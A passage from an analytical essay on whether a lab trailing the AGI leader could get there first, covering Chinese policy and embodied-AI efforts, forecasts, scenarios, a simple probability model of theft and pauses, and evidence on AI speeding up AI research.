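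The survey is therefore good evidence that doubts about scaling were common in early 2025, and weaker evidence that those doubts were right.

### Funded bets on other paths

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in early 2026. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and has said little about its method. By comparison, Sarma and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, or more than $800 million a day.

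The JEPA approach has had modest results so far. In June 2025 Meta reported that V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data, could control a robot arm in places it had not seen before. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects successfully 65 to 80 per cent of the time. This is useful evidence that a system can learn about the physical world from video, but that level of performance on simple tasks is a long way from AGI.

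The Chinese state gives more support to other paths. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), China is pursuing several paths at once, including large models like those in the West, brain-inspired AI, systems that link brains to computers, and embodied AI. Embodied AI learns by acting in the physical world or in a simulation, for example by controlling a robot.

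*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that many senior Chinese scientists think it unwise to rely on large models alone. One prominent critic, Song-Chun Zhu, recommends in Yuan (2025), *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, that China explore several paths, including models of human thinking and methods that need only "small data". China has few advanced chips, which gives it a reason to hope he is right.

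The most detailed evidence concerns embodied AI. In *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) trace official support back to at least May 2023, when Beijing's city government named embodied and brain-inspired AI among the new paths it wanted to explore. In February 2025 the city set targets for 2027 of more than 100 key technologies, about 10,000 robots in use and an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). A Shanghai centre aimed to collect 10 million entries of physical data by the end of 2025. A national guide grades embodied systems in stages, the last of which is AGI.

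These are mostly targets, and the $13.8 billion is the intended size of an industry, not a research budget. The published research is also small in scale. The 12 leading Chinese institutions in CSET's count produced at most 199 papers on embodied AI between January 2022 and September 2025, including 43 from Tsinghua University, although the number of papers rose quickly in 2025.

So far, the work has produced robots, simulators and shared datasets. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how well skills learned in simulation transfer to the real world, and how much of the research will bring AGI closer rather than just produce better robots. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025) say only that leadership in embodied AI could "in theory" put China ahead in the race to AGI.

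China has one advantage that chips cannot easily replace. It accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations, according to The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*. If AGI requires large amounts of data from machines at work, Chinese developers may be able to collect it faster. However, a fixed robot that repeats one weld generates much less useful data than one that has to deal with something new.

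Embodied AI may also be only a partial alternative to large models. Mu-ming Poo, a leading Chinese neuroscientist, says that a language model can serve as a robot's brain. Huang Tiejun, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, expects AGI to come from combining large models with the physical world. If they are right, a Chinese laboratory would still need an excellent large model, and the American leaders could add robots to theirs. A path that avoided large models would do more to offset their advantage in compute.

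### Whether China is trying to be first

A follower that is not trying to build AGI is unlikely to build it first, but there is good evidence that some Chinese companies are trying. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Others are less eager, such as Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, who says nobody yet knows how to reach that level of intelligence.

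The Chinese government's goals are less clear. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* notes that China's 2017 national AI plan treats general AI as a key to leading the world. In 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, called for the development of general AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* describes AGI as a top-priority project in the Party's technology planning.

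Part of the disagreement comes from translation. The Chinese phrase for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, software that can do several kinds of task. A few months after the Politburo's statement, an article in the Party newspaper People's Daily explained the phrase in this weaker sense. Anyone who reads every official use of the phrase as meaning human-level AI will find far more official interest in AGI than someone who doesn't.

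China's spending is better evidence than its official wording of whether its government expects AGI soon. ChinaTalk describes a funding round in which the industry ministry listed AGI as a focus, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and asked for data centres with only 1,024 graphics processors by 2025. An earlier national AI "megaproject" cost $300 million and paid for dozens of small research projects. A government that expected AGI soon would have budgeted more, although both programmes date from before DeepSeek's success in early 2025.

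Chinese policy gives more attention to putting AI to use. Most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, according to The Wire China. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* quotes a report that most delegates discussing AI at the 2024 National People's Congress saw AGI as a distant goal. American Affairs suggests that the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. The authorities have also been willing to delay products. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023, then had to wait months for a licence to open it to the public.

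CSET argues that China is pursuing both goals and that its scientists see no conflict between them. The goals can support each other, since products bring in money and data. But when chips are scarce, those used to serve customers are not available for research. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress partly to constraints on the industry. Some developers may emphasise cheap, widely used models because they lack the resources to compete at the frontier.

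The Chinese government's position has become somewhat more favourable to AGI, and its current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, mentions exploring paths to it. But Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) reports that Jacob Stokes, in the Center for a New American Security's report *Superpowers and AGI*, concludes that China does not currently pursue AGI as a formal national goal.

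A Chinese company could reach AGI first without a national programme, because one determined laboratory is enough. The lack of a programme matters mainly because it limits access to compute. DeepSeek and Moonshot want AGI but are short of chips, and only a government could quickly give either of them a large share of the country's supply.

### Forecasts of when, and of who

The best-known forecasts about AGI give a date and no winner. They also use very different definitions.

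| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Same survey, different question | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | One system passes four tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car | About 2033 |
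| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, spring 2026 | AI outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

The two questions in the researchers' survey describe almost the same achievement, since an occupation consists of tasks, yet the difference in wording moved the answers 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues also give two definitions of the milestone they date to 2047. In one, machines outperform people at every task, and in the other they do most jobs as well as a typical person.

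The question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers compete to make accurate predictions, requires a robot to build a model car from instructions. A Chinese company with good robots and a slightly weaker language model could pass that test while a laboratory with the best language model and no interest in robots failed it. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical work, so the robots would give that company no advantage.

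There is no well-tested forecast of who will reach AGI first. Bettors on the website Polymarket predict which company will have the best model at the end of a given month, but those bets depend on a public ranking based on users' votes and cover only the next few weeks of competition between chatbots. Forecasting the winner properly would require a definition of AGI, someone to judge whether a laboratory had met it, and a rule for cases where a laboratory succeeded in secret.

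Some Chinese researchers have answered the related question of how likely a Chinese company is to be the world's most advanced AI company in three to five years. Junyang Lin, who worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance at 20 per cent and thought even that was optimistic, according to the summary site Stellar Moments. Yao Shunyu of Tencent called the chance "quite high", because China has a record of quickly copying and improving technologies once someone has worked out how to make them, as with solar panels and electric cars.

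Neither Yao's examples nor Lin's 20 per cent is a forecast of who will reach AGI first. Yao's examples come from product markets, where a company that enters late can still win. Lin's 20 per cent includes cases where an American company builds AGI in year two and a Chinese company becomes the most advanced in year four.

### Scenarios

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes in detail one way AI might develop. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and leads throughout. Its Chinese rival starts about six months behind, steals the weights of an OpenBrain model in early 2027 and narrows the gap to about two months. It does not overtake OpenBrain, mainly because it has less compute.

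AI 2027 has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing because it fears the Chinese company. In the other, it slows down to make its systems safer, and the United States still stays ahead by pooling its companies' compute. Telling the story required choosing a winner, so the result is not an estimate of probability. The scenario shows in detail how a leader with a large compute advantage might keep its lead despite both a theft and a slowdown.

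Byrnes argues that a company much smaller than the leader could build superintelligence if getting there from the first impressive systems takes 30 person-years of research or less. *AI 2027* instead assumes that this takes a large amount of research, so the company with the most automated researchers wins.

Financial Express' *Anthropic says AGI could arrive by 2028* describes two scenarios for 2028 that Anthropic has published. In one, stricter export controls and faster adoption of AI give democratic countries a lead of one to two years. In the other, loopholes let China stay close to the frontier. The comparison is mainly an argument for the stricter controls.

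Stokes' report for CNAS mainly considers the case in which China reaches AGI first. He defines AGI as AI with human-level performance across a wide range of tasks and assumes that it can be built, so he gives no odds. He argues that being first would not automatically make a country dominant, because it would still have to turn AGI into economic growth, political influence and military power.

He also points out that an AGI programme is in many ways harder to detect than a nuclear one, because its chips, data centres and staff all have civilian uses. The United States might therefore not learn that it was about to lose the race. It might also mistake a commercial data centre for a secret AGI project and speed up in response.

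### Interests and past errors

Most of the people quoted on these questions would gain from being right or from being believed. Amodei needs investors to fund scaling, and LeCun needs them to fund an alternative. OpenAI says that China is determined to overtake the United States by 2030, which supports its case for government help. CSET, which itself monitors Chinese technology, recommends that the United States monitor Chinese AI more closely. Their arguments may still be sound, but a claim is more credible when people with opposite interests agree on it. Lin had a strong incentive to talk up Chinese AI, so his low estimate deserves more weight than the same figure from an American company.

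Forecasters have also tended to underestimate progress. The researchers' median date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The Metaculus date moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters have overestimated progress too. A review of old predictions found that people tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked.

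If experts underestimate how fast today's methods improve, they probably also underestimate the leader's chances, because the leader is furthest along with those methods and its rivals have less time to find other methods. But experts' forecasting record covers dates and benchmark scores, and forecasts of who will build AGI first can't be checked yet.

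## How the reasons combine

A simple calculation can show how the five reasons for doubting that the leader will reach AGI first affect one another. For example, a theft that barely helps a follower by itself can make that follower the favourite if the leader then pauses. The inputs are illustrative, so the results don't estimate anyone's real chances.

### The chance that the follower's date comes first

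The calculation has three inputs. D is the leader's average lead in months. Each actor's success date follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, so the actual date falls within s months of the average about two thirds of the time. The correlation r measures how closely the two dates move together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if anything that delays one actor delays the other equally.

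The follower's chance of winning is the probability that the date it reaches AGI, minus the leader's date, is below zero. This difference is D on average.

If the dates are independent, the variance of the difference between them (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of their variances, 2s². If the dates tend to move together, part of the variation cancels out in the subtraction, and the variance falls to 2s²(1 − r). The standard deviation of the difference is the square root of that, s√(2(1 − r)).

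Zero therefore lies D / (s√(2(1 − r))) standard deviations below the average difference. The follower's chance is the share of a bell curve that lies at least that far below its average. Statisticians write this share with the Greek letter Φ (phi):

follower's chance of being first = Φ(−D / (s√(2(1 − r))))

Φ(0) is 50 per cent, because half of a bell curve lies below its average. Φ(−1) is 16 per cent and Φ(−2) is about 2 per cent.

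Suppose that the leader is six months ahead and that s, the standard deviation of each actor's date for reaching AGI, is 24 months. If the two dates are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 33.9 months. The lead is 0.18 of that, so the follower's chance of reaching AGI first is Φ(−0.18), or 43 per cent. If the dates have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 10.7 months and the follower's chance to 29 per cent. With a correlation of 0.99, they fall to 3.4 months and 4 per cent.

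We can split each actor's AGI date into a shared part and an individual part. The shared part covers whatever would delay or help everyone, such as whether today's methods are good enough for AGI. Only the individual part can change the order in which actors reach AGI. Its standard deviation is 7.6 months if the correlation between dates is 0.9, and 2.4 months if the correlation is 0.99. Experts who disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive may disagree almost entirely about the shared part, so their disagreement does not by itself mean that a follower has a good chance of reaching AGI first.

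### Why convergence cuts both ways

When developers come to use the same methods, followers get closer to the leader, but there is also less room for luck.

| Leader's average lead | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 36% | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| 6 months | 43% | 29% | 4% |
| 2 months | 48% | 43% | 28% |

If convergence cuts the lead from 12 months to two and raises the correlation between the two actors' AGI dates from 0.9 to 0.99, the follower's chance of reaching AGI first rises from 13 to 28 per cent. But if the dates were independent before convergence, its chance falls from 36 to 28 per cent, even though the lead shrinks by the same ten months. A follower's benchmark scores can therefore approach the leader's while its chance of getting there first goes down.

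Taking another research path has the opposite effects. Suppose a follower six months behind copies the leader's methods so closely that the correlation is 0.99, and its chance of reaching AGI first is 4 per cent. If it switched to a path that takes a year longer on average but has a correlation of only 0.5 with the leader's, its chance would rise to 23 per cent. If the correlation had started at 0.9, the same switch would lower its chance from 29 to 23 per cent. Uncertainty about the right path is therefore most useful to a follower that has little hope of winning on the leader's path.

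### Theft followed by a pause

Suppose that the leader is six months ahead, the correlation is 0.9, and the follower has a 29 per cent chance of reaching AGI first. If the follower steals the leader's technology, the lead falls to two months, but the correlation rises to 0.99 because both now use the same technology. The follower's chance barely changes, falling to 28 per cent.

Now suppose that the leader pauses for three months.

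| | Leader does not pause | Leader pauses for three months |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 29% | 39% |
| Theft | 28% | 62% |

Without the theft, the pause halves the lead, but the follower is still less likely to reach AGI first. After the theft, the pause puts the follower a month ahead on average. The high correlation makes this small lead likely to hold, as it did for the leader's.

The calculation implies that stealing technology would not help a follower, which may seem odd. A real thief could use the stolen technology while continuing some of its own research, which would keep the correlation down. The calculation is more realistic for a follower that abandons its own approach and builds only on what it has stolen.

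### Which results depend on the inputs

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | No theft, no pause | Pause only | Theft only | Theft and pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 39% | 28% | 62% |
| s is 12 months | 13% | 29% | 12% | 72% |
| s is 48 months | 39% | 44% | 38% | 56% |
| Theft leaves the correlation at 0.9 | 29% | 39% | 43% | 54% |
| Theft raises the correlation to 0.999 | 29% | 39% | 3% | 82% |
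| Theft cuts the lead only to 4 months | 29% | 39% | 12% | 38% |

Theft shortens the lead, which helps the follower, but it also makes the two actors' AGI dates more correlated, which reduces the follower's chance of overtaking. The claim that theft alone makes little difference fails because it relies on these effects happening to cancel out. If theft cuts the lead from six months to two, it helps the follower as long as the new correlation is below about 0.989, and nobody can measure a correlation between AGI dates that precisely.

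The results for the pause are more reliable. In every row, it hurts the leader's chances more after a theft, though only slightly more if the theft leaves the correlation unchanged. For any s and any correlation below 1, the follower becomes the favourite only if the pause is longer than the remaining lead. In the last row, the theft leaves the leader four months ahead, so it is still ahead on average after a three-month pause.

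### Fear and secrecy

The formula treats the pause as fixed, but a leader decides whether to pause partly based on how close its rivals are. If it knew that a theft had cut its lead to two months, it would probably not pause for three months. In the race models with a cautious leader, the leader also often refuses to pause alone when its lead is small.

The 62 per cent therefore applies mainly when the leader doesn't know about the theft and so still pauses. If the leader discovers the theft half the time and then cancels the pause, the follower's chance is 45 per cent, halfway between 28 and 62.

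Fear of theft can also make a leader drop its caution when nobody has stolen anything. RAND bases its model of the race on how governments perceive the benefits of being first and the risks of speeding up. On that view, a false rumour of theft could have the same effect as an actual theft. In the example, cancelling the pause would lower the follower's chance from 39 per cent back to 29 per cent, but the leader would lose three months of safety work.

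Guarding against theft may also slow the leader down. If fewer employees can see the weights and the most important methods, more of them have to wait for permission or repeat work that a colleague has already done. There is little public evidence of how large this effect is. If the leader would otherwise need five years on average to reach AGI, and strict secrecy slowed its work by 5 per cent, it would get there just over three months later.

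| | Leader does not pause | Leader pauses for three months |
|---|---|---|
| Strict secrecy, no theft | 40% | 51% |
| No secrecy, theft | 28% | 62% |

In this example, the benefits of secrecy outweigh its drawbacks only if the leader intends to pause. The comparison overstates those benefits by assuming that theft is certain without secrecy and impossible with it. However, it also omits a benefit, since secrecy would stop rivals from learning the leader's methods legally.

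### When a lead feeds on itself

So far, the lead has stayed the same or shrunk. It could also grow, because a leader can use its better AI to earn money, buy chips and do more research. In the extreme case, which RAND economist Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage, the leader's technology, use of AI and investment strengthen one another, and the income gap widens until the follower can't realistically close it.

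Sytsma's model assumes that AGI already exists and can replace human workers in any job. It therefore describes what a lead is worth after the race, and Sytsma says that it does not predict who will build AGI first. But similar feedback could widen a lead before AGI, since laboratories already use income from their current models to pay for the next ones.

The model has two groups of countries, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their technology, in how widely their economies use AI, and in their hardware. When there is enough hardware and the leader's initial advantages have faded, two equations describe how the first two gaps change each year:

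change in technology gap = −p × technology gap + m × use gap

change in use gap = −q × use gap + n × technology gap

Here p and q are the rates at which the gaps would shrink on their own, as the follower copies the leader's technology (p) and learns to use it (q). A p of 0.14 would halve the technology gap in about five years. The other two numbers measure feedback. A leader that uses AI more widely learns more from experience (m), and better technology is easier to put to use (n).

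The gaps close if p × q is greater than m × n, and grow if it is smaller. Suppose that p and q are both 0.2 and the two gaps are the same size. If m and n are both 0.1, each gap shrinks by 20 per cent a year but the feedback adds back 10 per cent, so it falls by 10 per cent overall. If m and n are both 0.3, the feedback adds 30 per cent, so each gap grows by 10 per cent a year, even though the follower is copying the leader and both gaps would close without the feedback.

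If better AI also speeds up AI research enough, p becomes negative and the technology gap grows by itself. The gaps then widen no matter how weak the other feedback is.

Even when a hardware shortage limits how much AI the leader can use, the leader can spend its higher income on more hardware, use more AI and learn from it, which raises its income again. If its income were 100 times the follower's and it invested 10 per cent in hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire income on hardware every year. Slow investment delays the widening of the gap but does not prevent it. A follower that matches the leader's technology through cleverer methods, as DeepSeek nearly did, may therefore still fall behind later. Sytsma points out that such gains do not necessarily close the gap in how widely each side uses AI, and do not narrow the gap in infrastructure.

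Few of the numbers in the equations are known, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The conditions for the gaps to close held in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gaps tended to widen, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. Extending the head start from three months to two years made the 100-fold gap more common but hardly changed how often the gaps closed. In this model, whether a lead lasts depends much more on the feedback than on the length of the head start.

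These proportions depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew p evenly between −0.5, where the technology gap grows by itself, and 0.3, where it shrinks. That range alone makes p negative in about 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a negative p. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 simulations with a positive p, or about 5 per cent, reached that gap.

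The limit of −0.5 depends on several guesses. Sytsma assumes that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a gap after rivals had copied what they could. If rivals could copy nearly everything, p would probably stay positive.

The model also leaves out chance. Research in it progresses smoothly, so a follower cannot make the lucky discovery that is its best hope in other race models. The simulations still show that a follower's chances depend on whether AI speeds up the leader's research more than the follower's.

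### AI that speeds up AI research

Laboratories report that AI is already speeding up their research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added in May 2026. In one regular test, Claude tries to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Its average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. OpenAI also sees "early signs" of AI improving itself, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

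The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

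According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. METR says the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent from the public version, so outsiders have to take that estimate largely on trust.

A laboratory that doubles its speed will not necessarily keep getting faster. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress would continue to speed up if the laboratory added no more people or chips. They call such a speed-up self-sustaining acceleration.

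Improvements become harder to find. In recent years, the efficiency of AI methods has roughly tripled each year, but so has developers' research effort. On this evidence, a laboratory needs 15 per cent more research effort to make the next 15 per cent gain in efficiency as quickly as the last. A gain of that size adds about one point to a model's score on Epoch AI's index. Progress will therefore slow down unless each extra point makes research about 15 per cent more productive or the laboratory adds people or chips.

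Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point. Anthropic's researchers said in early 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company's best models then scored about 16 points higher than in February 2025, and a 9 per cent gain compounded 16 times is roughly a fourfold increase. The researchers probably overestimated their own productivity, which would put the true gain per point even further below 15 per cent.

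But the figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model in the autumn told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model scored less than about five points higher than Mythos 5, that doubling would exceed the threshold. This is weak evidence, because the polls were informal and asked people about their own tasks, while the threshold applies to research as a whole, including experiments that need chips.

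Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reviews published experiments and reaches a similar conclusion. Some systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at improving themselves, but no study has shown that such improvement reliably accelerates. This is compatible with Anthropic's progress. METR found a laboratory that was working faster while its computing power was also growing, so METR's results do not show what would happen if computing power stopped growing.

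### When faster research would end a follower's chances

A leader can pull away by speeding up more than its rivals, even if research does not keep accelerating. Suppose again that the leader needs 60 months on average and the follower 66, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two times. The table assumes that working faster reduces an actor's average wait and the uncertainty about its date by the same proportion.

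| Change in research speed | Average lead | Follower's chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 29% |
| Leader doubles, follower unchanged | 36 months | Under 1% |
| Leader doubles, follower speeds up by half | 14 months | 3% |
| Both double | 3 months | 29% |

If both actors double their speed, the lead becomes shorter in months but stays just as secure. The follower's chance of reaching AGI first almost disappears only if the leader has better AI researchers, or many more of them, for most of the race.

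METR found that Anthropic had three internal models better than anything the public had seen, which would give it an advantage over a follower that had to use released models. But other leading laboratories may have equally good internal models. Followers are also trying to automate research. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has set up a laboratory for self-improving AI and hopes to "leapfrog the current paradigm" without enormous amounts of compute. In 2024 it published a training method that a language model had discovered. That is a long way from AGI, but it shows that followers can use AI for research too.

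A follower could also gain speed by stealing a model that does research. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic plans to make its AI harder to steal by the time AI lets it make two years' progress in one. METR's best guess of a 1.9-fold speed-up is close to that threshold, although Anthropic said in August that it had not crossed it.

### When a late discovery could still reverse the order

Faster research helps only with the problems AI can solve. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a "growth spurt" could end. Suppose building a model involves two kinds of work, each using half the compute, and automated researchers can improve only one of them. If they make it ten times as efficient, the model needs 55 per cent as much compute as before. Even if that work needed no compute, the model would still need 50 per cent. Further progress would then depend on the other kind of work, which the leader's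 automated researchers can't improve.

AI is likely to be most useful where a program can quickly check the answer, as in Anthropic's speed test. It may be less useful for finding a completely new design. In another experiment, Anthropic gave Claude an open problem in AI safety and let it devise its own experiments. Claude closed 97 per cent of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one, compared with 23 per cent for two researchers working for about a week. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the result did not carry over well to full-sized models. Anthropic says progress could stall until somebody has a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer, though it considers this unlikely.

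Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that automated research on the leader's present path reaches AGI, and that a follower would then have a 1 per cent chance of being first. In the other 20 per cent of cases, AGI requires an idea that the automated researchers cannot find, and the follower has a 40 per cent chance of finding it and reaching AGI first. The follower's overall chance is about 9 per cent, almost all of it from the cases that require a new idea.

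A follower that had the idea would still have to turn it into AGI before the leader caught up. If the follower needed six months and the leader, working twice as fast, needed three, the follower would win only if it kept the idea secret for more than three months. If the leader worked ten times as fast, the follower would have to keep it secret for almost five and a half months. The follower would therefore have good reason not to release an early version, even if it badly needed the money.
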